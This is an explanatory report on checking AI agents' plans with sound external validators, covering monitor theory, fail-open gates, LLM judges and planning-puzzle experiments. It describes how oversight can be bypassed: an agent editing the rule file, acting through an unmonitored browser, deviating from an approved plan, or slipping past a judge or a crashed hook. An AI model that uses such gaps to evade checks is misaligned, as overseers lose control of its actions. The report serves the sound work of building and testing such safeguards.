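# Checking an AI agent's plan with a sound external validator before it acts

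## What a plan validator is and what "sound" means

A plan validator is a program that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against written rules before those actions take effect. The agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, commands or a robot's controls. These agents issue refunds, change databases and steer machines, and many of their actions cannot be undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment and a collision as examples of what a bad plan can cause. A plan can read well and still break a rule, so the validator runs outside the model and does not use the model's own assessment of the plan.

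Judging an agent by its results is not a substitute for validating its plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that an agent may reach its goal after taking an illegal step.

### Plans, states and rules

The vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. A state describes the world at one moment, as far as the validator tracks it. An action turns one state into another, and a plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that should reach a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use the standard definition, which has a starting state s₀, a set of goal states, and a function γ that gives the state resulting from an action in a given state. If γ gives no next state, the action is not applicable. For example, taking a tomato out of a fridge is not applicable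 while the fridge is closed. A plan is executable if every action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. The function γ is the validator's world model, its description of what each action changes.

Most rules that people care about cover more than whether a plan reaches its goal. "Check the customer's identity before refunding" is a rule about order, and "never delete the backup" applies at every moment. A specification states such rules in a language with exact meaning, often temporal logic, which can express what must always hold and in what order things must happen. Dantas and colleagues write π for the plan and φ for the property it should have. The validator then only has to determine whether π ⊨ φ, which reads "plan π satisfies property φ".

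For example, suppose an account holds 100 and must never fall below 40, and an agent plans to pay a supplier in three transfers of 30. The state is the balance, b. The world model has one rule, which is that a transfer of x changes b to b − x. The property φ is that b ≥ 40 in every state the plan passes through. The plan takes the balance from 100 to 70, then to 40, then to 10, so it does not satisfy φ. Checking the last transfer command by itself would not reveal this, because it is identical to the first two.

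### Checking the whole plan, each action, or a trial run

A whole-plan check does this arithmetic before any money moves. It rejects the plan, so the balance stays at 100 and the agent can propose another plan.

A per-action check evaluates each transfer when the agent issues it. If the checker tracks the balance, it passes the first two transfers and stops the third. The rule holds, but the agent has already sent 60 to a supplier who expected 90, and if a part-payment is worse than none, the check came too late. If the checker evaluates each transfer in isolation, with a limit of 30 per transfer, it passes all three, and the account ends at 10, which breaks the rule.

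In a trial run, someone executes the plan on a copy of the account and looks at the resulting balances. Here that gives the same verdict as the arithmetic, because a transfer has only one possible effect.

Researchers need two measures because of the half-finished payment. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no stated rule, and safe success is the share in which it also completed the task correctly. An agent that does nothing scores 100% on conformance but zero on safe success.

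Given all this, whole-plan checking looks like the obvious choice, but it needs a whole plan. Many agents decide on the next step only after seeing the result of the last one, and for them a checker can examine only the steps that exist so far. Dantas and colleagues describe this as the basic trade between the two: checking during execution copes with plans that the agent makes up as it goes, and cannot rule on actions the agent has not yet generated. (Checking afterwards is useful for audits and prevents nothing.)

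A whole-plan check also protects only if the agent carries out the plan that passed, and it may not. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had two people judge whether agents preserved the structure of their declared plans in *ALFWorld*, a set of simulated household tasks in text form. Across 100 runs, the two judges agreed poorly, with a kappa score (0 means chance, 1 means perfect) between 0.19 and 0.42 depending on the model. One agent that had to heat a tomato opened the microwave three times and closed it twice. If people cannot tell whether a run followed its plan, they learn little about the run from the plan's approval. The clean fix is to have an ordinary program execute the approved plan step by step, so that the model cannot improvise. Otherwise, each action still has to be checked.

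### Sound and complete

A validator is sound if it never passes a plan π that breaks the specification φ in the world model it uses. In symbols, π ⊨ φ whenever the validator passes π. A validator is complete if it never rejects a plan that meets the specification, which means it passes π whenever π ⊨ φ. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that rejects every plan is sound and one that passes every plan is complete.

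In the account example, a validator that computes every balance exactly is both sound and complete. A validator that only checks that no transfer exceeds 30 is neither. It passes three transfers that leave 10 in the account, which is below the required 40, and it rejects a single transfer of 60 that would leave exactly 40. The same validator is sound and complete if the rule is "no transfer above 30", so a claim of soundness means little unless we know which specification it refers to. The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the bank charges a fee that the model leaves out, two approved transfers of 30 put the account below 40.

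Useful validators are often sound and incomplete. Suppose the agent plans two transfers now and another only if a deposit of 30 has arrived. This plan never takes the balance below 40. A simple validator might ignore the condition, assume the last transfer could happen without the deposit, and reject the plan. This is called over-approximation. The validator allows for everything an action might do, so it misses no violations but raises false alarms. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) defines a verifier with the same trade-off. It may approve a plan only if every precondition is a confirmed fact or follows from confirmed facts by sound rules of inference, and if the plan's effects, applied in order, meet the goal. When the rules fail to derive something true, the system takes extra time to ask more questions or rejects a good plan, but it does not approve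 a bad one.

Some of the literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a code-analysis tool complete if it finds every violation and sound if it raises no false alarms, the reverse of the usage here. A talk abstract from the programming conference SPLASH (2016) traces part of the confusion to two traditions. People who analyse programs without running them call an analysis sound if it catches all bugs, while people who analyse programs by running them call it sound if it warns only of real ones. This report always uses "sound" to mean that no violation gets through.

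### Four kinds of checker

**Formal verifiers** prove statements about every possible run of a plan. *Soteria* (2026), a recent example, checks before a plan runs that every tool call meets that tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck partway, and that every possible execution obeys the policy. It turns these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to Dafny, an automated program verifier. When a plan calls a sub-plan, the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract, which states what must hold before it starts and what will hold when it ends. This keeps the proofs small. Formal verification is especially useful when some values are still unknown. If the agent will learn the amount x from an invoice later, a verifier can prove that a plan which pays only when x ≤ 60 keeps the account at 40 or more, whatever x turns out to be.

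Symbolic plan checkers test only one plan from one starting state. They go through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. These are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and VAL is a long-standing checker for PDDL plans. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed pairing such checkers with a language model that guesses plans. When the checker rejects a plan, it returns feedback, ranging from a bare rejection to a list of every fault, and the model tries again. The combined system's soundness comes entirely from the checker, but its completeness depends on the model, because the checker can approve only plans the model proposes.

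**Simulators** run the plan in an imitation of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues accept them as substitutes for a symbolic checker, but note that someone has to write the simulator too. Whether a simulator is sound depends on how many outcomes it covers. Suppose a card payment of 20 could reach the account at any time. If no card payment arrives during a single trial run of two transfers, the run ends with a balance of 40 and looks fine, but the real balance may drop to 20. A simulator that runs every outcome the world model allows can be sound. That is feasible for a handful of outcomes but not for a busy street, so most simulators run only a sample of the possible outcomes.

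**LLM judges** are language models that approve or reject actions. They are not sound, but they can still be very useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The judge blocked 937 of them (89%) and let 116 through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The misses are failures of soundness, and the wrongful blocks are failures of completeness.

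Even a perfect score on such a test would not make a judge sound, because soundness is a claim about all plans and a test covers only some. A judge can also be persuaded, unlike an arithmetic check, so Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own explanations from what the judge reads. In most of the misses they examined, however, the judge had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user's words covered the action. One question of this kind is whether "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) authorises overwriting the project's history. No formal verifier, plan checker or simulator can address it until someone has turned it into an exact rule.

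### From the rule to the gate

Dantas and colleagues divide the work into specification, where someone writes the rule; verification, where a validator checks the plan against it; and enforcement, where something acts on the verdict. Soundness is a property of verification only. If the person who writes the rule types 4 instead of 40, a sound validator will check plans against a minimum of 4. The verdict also has no effect unless actions have to pass through a gate that applies it.

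Computer security settled what such a gate needs half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a "reference monitor" that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

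- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must run every time. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security machinery and need the same protection and scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of a proof of correctness.

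Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, except when the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

The conditions apply to agents with little change. The first is not met if the agent can edit the file holding the 40 floor. The second is not met if the agent can reach the bank's website through a browser while the validator checks only the transfer tool. A large language model used as the judge falls far short of the third, because nobody can yet test one exhaustively or prove it correct.

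If the validator crashes or does not answer, a gate that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open lets it through. Failing open is a common default. Claude Code lets developers attach a script, called a hook, that runs before each tool call and can block it. Anthropic's documentation warns that if the script crashes, runs out of time or has a mistyped address, the action normally goes ahead. The same happens if the script ends with exit code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, because only code 2 means "block". To make the gate fail closed, developers have to set the onFailure option to "block". Gatekeeper, which checks changes to clusters of machines running the Kubernetes system, has a similar default. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that the rules go unenforced while the checker is unreachable, and that a later audit should find any violations that got through.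 If the gate fails open, even a sound validator guarantees nothing during an outage, so the third transfer would go out.

A gate that fails closed can block its own repair. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training course from iximiuz Labs, retells an outage in which a checker stopped working and the cluster refused every change that needed the checker's approval, including the changes needed to restart the checker. Such a gate therefore needs a repair route that does not pass through it. Anderson's reasoning about programs that skip the check applies to that route too, so it needs the same protection and scrutiny as the gate.

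## Theory of what a check before execution can guarantee

Even if no plan can run without a validator's approval, the validator cannot decide every question about a plan, and its decisions apply only to its model of the world. Planning theory and computer security have theorems on both limits, most of them decades old. These theorems also explain why it can make sense to let an unreliable AI model propose plans.

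### Checking a plan is easier than finding one

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a very simple form of planning in which a state is a list of conditions that are each true or false. STRIPS is a planning system from 1971 whose notation influenced PDDL. With n conditions and L actions, a symbolic plan checker needs at most about 2nL lookups and updates to check a plan. A plan of 50 actions over 1,000 conditions therefore needs about 100,000 steps, which take a fraction of a second. This is well within polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

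Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Fifty true-or-false conditions allow 2⁵⁰ states, about a million billion, and the only route to the goal may pass through a large share of them. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems.

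The proof has two parts. The first shows that planning needs little memory. A program can look for a halfway state that the start leads to and that leads to the goal, then split each half in the same way, storing only a few states at once. The second shows why time is the obstacle. One can rewrite any computation that uses limited memory as a planning problem, with each step of the machine as an action, so a fast planner would be a fast solver for all such computations. The problem stays this hard even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It gets easier if actions can make conditions true but never false, because the shortest plan then has no more actions than there are conditions.

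This asymmetry favours the arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, in which a language model generates candidate plans and an exact checker accepts or rejects them. But checking is fast only relative to the length of the plan, and in the worst case even the shortest plan is exponentially long. Branches are a more practical problem, because a plan with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row is short to write down but has about a billion possible runs. A validator cannot check them one by one, so it has to analyse many runs together, as formal verifiers do, and this is not guaranteed to be quick.

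### What a monitor can enforce

An agent that decides each step as it goes has no whole plan to check, so the gate can only watch the steps and intervene. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that sees each step as it comes and can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad happens". A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. The 40 floor is a safety property because once the balance has dropped to 10, a later deposit doesn't undo the violation. "The supplier eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, a rule of the form "something good eventually happens". However long the agent has delayed, it might still pay, so the monitor can never identify a violation.

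A monitor observes only the steps taken so far, and the program might stop at any time, so the monitor may let a run continue only if the run would be acceptable if it ended there. It must also catch every bad run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet both requirements. Schneider illustrates this limit with a seller who takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller might not act at all.

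A monitor also cannot enforce a rule against leaking secrets, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the current run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "send no messages after reading a file", but this also blocks harmless messages. Time limits are safety properties, but a monitor cannot enforce those either. If an agent must answer an alarm within 60 seconds, halting the agent does not prevent it from missing the deadline.

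Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor recognises every relevant step. The rule about messages works only if someone has identified all the ways to send one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with an email tool might also be able to send messages through web forms, shared documents and comments in public code.

A validator that has the whole plan can do better on liveness. Because the plan is finite, the validator can read all of it and confirm that the last step pays the supplier. This shows only that the plan would succeed if it ran to the end. The validator can't guarantee that it will, because it can block a transfer but can't make a bank's server respond.

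### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Shields for robots do something similar when they replace a dangerous movement with a safe one. An edit automaton can also hold actions back while making it appear to the program that they have run, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

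This would solve the part-payment problem. Suppose the account holds 100, and the rule is that the supplier gets 90 or nothing and the balance never falls below 40. The monitor withholds the first two transfers of 30 while reporting to the agent that they went through. When the agent issues the third, the monitor calculates that the batch would leave 10 and drops all three transfers. The account still holds 100, and there is no part-payment to resolve.

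Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. Transparency in a monitor is roughly equivalent to completeness in a validator. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, edit automata can meet both requirements for a class of rules called renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor enforces this rule by withholding all the program's actions until the program performs an audit, but it doesn't make the program perform one.

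A monitor cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, but it runs forever and always opens the next file before closing the previous one. The program obeys the rule because it eventually closes each file, yet after it opens the first, at least one file is always open. A monitor that waits until all files are closed before releasing the program's actions would therefore hold them back forever.

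The bigger practical limit is that many actions are useful only once they reach the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which a monitor cannot withhold until the reply arrives. If an agent needs the bank's confirmation number for one transfer before it can request the next, the monitor has to let the first transfer through or stop the work. Agents do much of their work through outside services, so withholding actions will often fail for the ones people most want to control.

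### When the plan is a program

A list of transfers is easy to check because every action is written out. Coding agents often write a script instead, with loops and calculations, so the validator has to work out what the script will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. His result covers any question about what programs do when they run, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

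No validator can always tell whether a script will take the account's balance below 40. For any computation that does not touch the account, we can write a script that runs it and then transfers 90. The script breaks the rule exactly when the computation finishes, so such a validator could tell us whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

A validator that takes arbitrary scripts as input, always answers and never passes a bad script must therefore reject some good ones. This over-approximation is also unavoidable for validators that check shell commands. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. To enforce the rule "the program eventually stops", a checker can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. This checker is sound, but it wrongly rejects every program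 that stops after more than 100 steps.

Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm for all programs, so checking is still possible under narrower conditions. One option is to restrict the language. If plans have no unbounded loops and every value comes from a limited range, there are only finitely many runs, and a validator can in principle cover them all. Another is to require the agent to supply a proof that its script obeys the rule. Schneider describes this approach, called proof-carrying code. The agent has to find the proof, which is the hard part, and the checker only has to verify it. A script without a valid proof does not run.

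The remaining option is to check during execution. Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor that can also read the program enforces strictly more policies than any check made beforehand. It can run the same analysis at the start, and where no analysis could give an answer, it can wait to intervene until the program is about to do something forbidden. But a monitor may intervene so late that half-finished work has to be undone, so they do not conclude that monitors are always better.

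Free text poses a different problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) studies external filters that screen a language model's prompts or outputs for harmful content. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such filtering faces significant computational barriers, and argues that alignment will not be achieved by leaving judgment to a filter separate from the model.

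That result does not rule out external validators, because their task can be narrower. A filter has to recognise harm in open-ended text and still let useful text through, whereas a validator for money transfers reads an amount and an account number and can refuse anything it cannot parse. The result still matters for plans that contain free text, such as the body of an email. A validator can soundly limit who receives the email and how many emails the agent sends, but judging whether the text will do harm would require it to solve the same problem as the filter.

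### From the model to the world

The guarantees so far hold in the world model. They also hold in the real world if we assume that the model's starting state correctly describes the real one and that, for every action in every situation, the model allows every outcome that can really occur.

Let M(s, a) be the set of states that the model allows after action a in state s. Suppose the agent carries out the plan a₁, …, aₙ, and let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be correct descriptions of the states that the world passes through. By the assumption, sᵢ is in M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n, so the real run is one of the runs that the model allows. A sound validator passes the plan only if every one of those runs satisfies φ, so if the plan passes, the real run satisfies φ.

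The check guarantees that a plan that passes in the world model is safe in the world, provided the model includes every real outcome. "Safe" means only that the plan satisfies φ, and φ can refer only to things the model tracks. If the model tracks only the balance, the check cannot guarantee that the money goes to the right supplier. The model must also include what other people and programs do in the meantime, such as a card payment that arrives between two transfers.

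The earlier example of the missing bank fee shows how the guarantee fails. The agent plans two transfers of 30 from an account that holds 100 and has a minimum balance of 40, and the bank may charge a fee on each transfer.

| Fee per transfer in the world model | Final balance in the model | Verdict | If the real fee is 0 | If the real fee is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Pass | Balance is 40, rule kept | Balance is 38, rule broken |
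| Anything from 0 to 2 | 36 to 40 | Reject | False alarm | Correct rejection |

When the model has no fee, the validator's arithmetic is right and its verdict is sound in the sense defined earlier. But the assumption that there is no fee fails at the first transfer, when the real balance becomes 69 and the model allows only 70. The wider model includes the real outcome whether the fee is 0 or 1, so the guarantee holds, but the validator raises a false alarm when there is no fee.

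The more uncertain the fee, the fewer plans the validator can pass while keeping its guarantee. If fees can reach F, then n transfers can pay out at most 60 − nF in total. With fees of up to 2, two transfers can pay out 56 between them. If the fee is known only to be no more than 30, the validator will pass a single transfer of up to 30 and no pair of transfers at all.

Reading the balance after the first transfer recovers some of this loss. If the bank charges the same fee each time and the balance is 70, the fee must be zero, and the other transfer will pass a new check. However, the agent has to make the first transfer before it knows whether it can make the second.

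When nobody can list every outcome, a weaker, probabilistic guarantee may still be possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a simple version. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the check will obey the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (This takes ε as the chance of an error given that the model has been right so far.) An error rate of one in 1,000 gives about 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000. An estimate of ε from ordinary plans may be too low for an agent that keeps revising its plan until the validator passes it, since some plans pass only because the model is wrong about them.

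### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows to what extent the system meets the specification in the model. The world model should cover all the system's potential effects that bear on the specification, and should over-approximate them where feasible. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that converges with more computation.

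They argue that testing cannot give the same assurance because it relies on the future resembling the test. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles without trouble, but other drivers might then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

The approach is an ideal that systems can meet to varying degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. They also rank specifications, from none to a complete account of what humans want.

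The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for open settings. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world, and would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong.

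Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. The fee range works this way, but the method covers only uncertainty that someone thought to include, and a wide enough range rules out almost every action.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because the system only needs to predict the results of the one plan it has chosen, while the validator's model has to cover every outcome of any plan it might pass. People also can't inspect an accurate model inside an AI system, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy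 and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, since people can then examine it and find the missing fee, but writing it down does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

People are the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should give a set of possible human behaviours rather than predict what a person will do, and that the verifier should check the specification against each behaviour in the set. A reader of the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the set contained everything a person might do after a conversation with an AI system, the verifier would probably reject most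 conversations. The approach looks far more promising for systems whose rules people wrote, such as bank ledgers and software. In the comments on the same post, one sceptic agreed that better software security would be great but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda".

The largest public programme of this kind has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the strand that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast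 that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a revised plan by the programme's current director, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into open-source tools for formal modelling and verification. It also gives up an important part of the original aim. Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

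In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that effort.

Making proofs easier to produce would not settle whether the world model is right. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The revised plan also includes monitors that compare what happens during a run with what the model allows. In the account example, a monitor would find 69 where the model allows only 70, in time to stop the second transfer.

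## Experiments on planning puzzles with exact checkers

Puzzles show most clearly what a sound validator adds, because their rules are complete and no condition missing from them can make a plan fail. Researchers can give a model the same tasks with and without the validator and count the valid plans. The most common puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks until they match a goal arrangement.

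### Checking a plan step by step

The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
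```

Here ?x stands for any block. The preconditions are that nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. The effects are that the hand holds the block and all three preconditions become false. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same.

A checker like VAL takes the action definitions, the starting state, the goal and the plan, and works as follows:

1. Test whether each precondition of the next action is true in the current state.
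2. If one is false, stop and return the step and the unmet precondition.
3. Otherwise, apply the effects to get the new state, and go on to the next action.
4. After the last action, test whether every goal condition is true.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) includes a faulty plan by GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The plan's goal is a single stack with yellow on blue, blue on red and red on orange.

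| Step | Action | Stacks afterwards, top block first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | orange, yellow, red / blue |
| 1–2 | Unstack orange, put it down | yellow, red / orange / blue |
| 3–4 | Unstack yellow, stack it on orange | yellow, orange / red / blue |
| 5–6 | Pick up blue, stack it on red | yellow, orange / blue, red |
| 7–8 | Unstack yellow, stack it on blue | orange / yellow, blue, red |
| 9 | Pick up red | Not applicable, because red is not clear |

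The checker returns step 9 and the unmet precondition "red is clear". GPT-4's plan had three more steps, which no longer matter.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

In what Kambhampati and colleagues call "LLM-Modulo", a model proposes plans and an external checker tests them. The checker is a set of critics, each of which tests one aspect of the plan, such as timing or the use of resources. A controller combines their feedback into the model's next prompt. The loop ends when the critics pass a plan or when it reaches a limit on rounds.

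Hard critics check correctness and must be sound. Soft critics judge things like style and can be language models. People help write the rules once for each domain and help fill gaps in each request, but they take no part in the rounds.

Suppose the loop has n hard critics, and critic i is sound for a rule φᵢ. The loop returns a plan π only if every hard critic passes it, so π satisfies every rule from φ₁ to φₙ. This guarantee does not cover rules that no critic checks. If a language model translates the plan into the critics' format, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, the guarantee applies only to the translation, so that is the version that should run.

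The loop isn't guaranteed to return a plan. The model may not produce a valid plan within the limit, an incomplete critic may reject the valid plans the model produces, or no valid plan may exist. Users can't tell these cases apart from the outcome alone, because a plan checker tests only the plans it is given and can't show that all others would fail.

### Self-criticism or an exact checker

If a model could check its own plans reliably, nobody would need to write the critics. Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do this on 100 tasks from each of four puzzles. Besides Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (colour a network so that no two linked points share a colour) and a disguised Blocksworld in which, for example, "pick up" becomes "attack". In one setup, GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.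 In the others, an exact checker criticised the answers instead. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 as its own critic | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names the first error | 15 separate guesses, checker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
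| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-criticism made three of the four scores worse. In a separate test of GPT-4's judgement, the model rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so the self-criticism loop kept discarding good answers. In Blocksworld it rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones, which is the more serious error when the check decides whether an agent may act.

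The plan in the earlier table shows how this goes wrong. GPT-4 rejected it on the grounds that blue was on yellow at step 7, but blue was on red. Two attempts later, it approved a plan that met only one of the three goal conditions, ending with yellow on orange, orange on blue and blue on red.

Much of the checker's benefit came from selecting correct answers. GPT-4 got no feedback in the runs shown in the last column, yet it scored well above its single-answer results. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, with no checker, the Blocksworld score stayed at 42%. They conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. Their Blocksworld result doesn't fit this conclusion well, since GPT-4 solved 27 more tasks when told the first error than when told only that its plan was wrong.

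The guessing results also show why the loop can end without a valid plan. With the same 40% chance of success on every Blocksworld task, 15 independent GPT-4 guesses would have included a valid plan more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁵). The actual figure was 68%, and 25 guesses raised it only to 72%. Some tasks were beyond the model, and a checker cannot help if the model never proposes a valid plan.

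Google DeepMind researchers later got much better results from self-criticism. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to check plans as VAL does, by looking up each action's preconditions, testing them and writing out the resulting state. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, the model's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a majority vote of five critiques per round, and to 91.5% when VAL was the critic. The instruction to verify each action seems to have been decisive, since a prompt without it raised the score only from 56.1% to 57.5% on a set with up to seven blocks.

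A well-instructed model that critiques its own plans can solve nearly as many tasks as one that relies on an exact checker, so GPT-4's failure does not apply to language models in general. But the two setups fail differently. With VAL as the critic, a failure leaves the agent without an approved plan. When the model was its own critic, its most frequent error was approving a bad plan, which an agent would then execute.

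### Travel, meetings and calendars

Blocksworld is a toy problem, so Kambhampati's group also tried the loop on planning requests in ordinary language. The hardest tests used 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person on $1,400. The prompt includes data on flights, restaurants and rooms. Among other things, the critics check the format, the budget, the room type and whether each restaurant is in the data. The loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on these requests from 4.4% to 20.6% within ten rounds (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*).

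Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, then tested newer models on TravelPlanner and three other sets, again with ten rounds. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel with a budget | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
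| Routes through 3–10 cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The loop raised every score but often ended without a correct plan. On the 200 ten-city routes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct plans rose from 8 to 15 and GPT-4o's from 0 to 6.

The most effective changes helped the models propose better plans. When a critic had ruled out a room, deleting it from the next prompt raised GPT-4o's score on travel puzzles from 21% to 36%. Asking for several plans per round raised GPT-4o-mini's score on calendar puzzles from 62% to 87%. Feedback that named one error worked about as well as feedback that named them all, and both worked better than a bare rejection.

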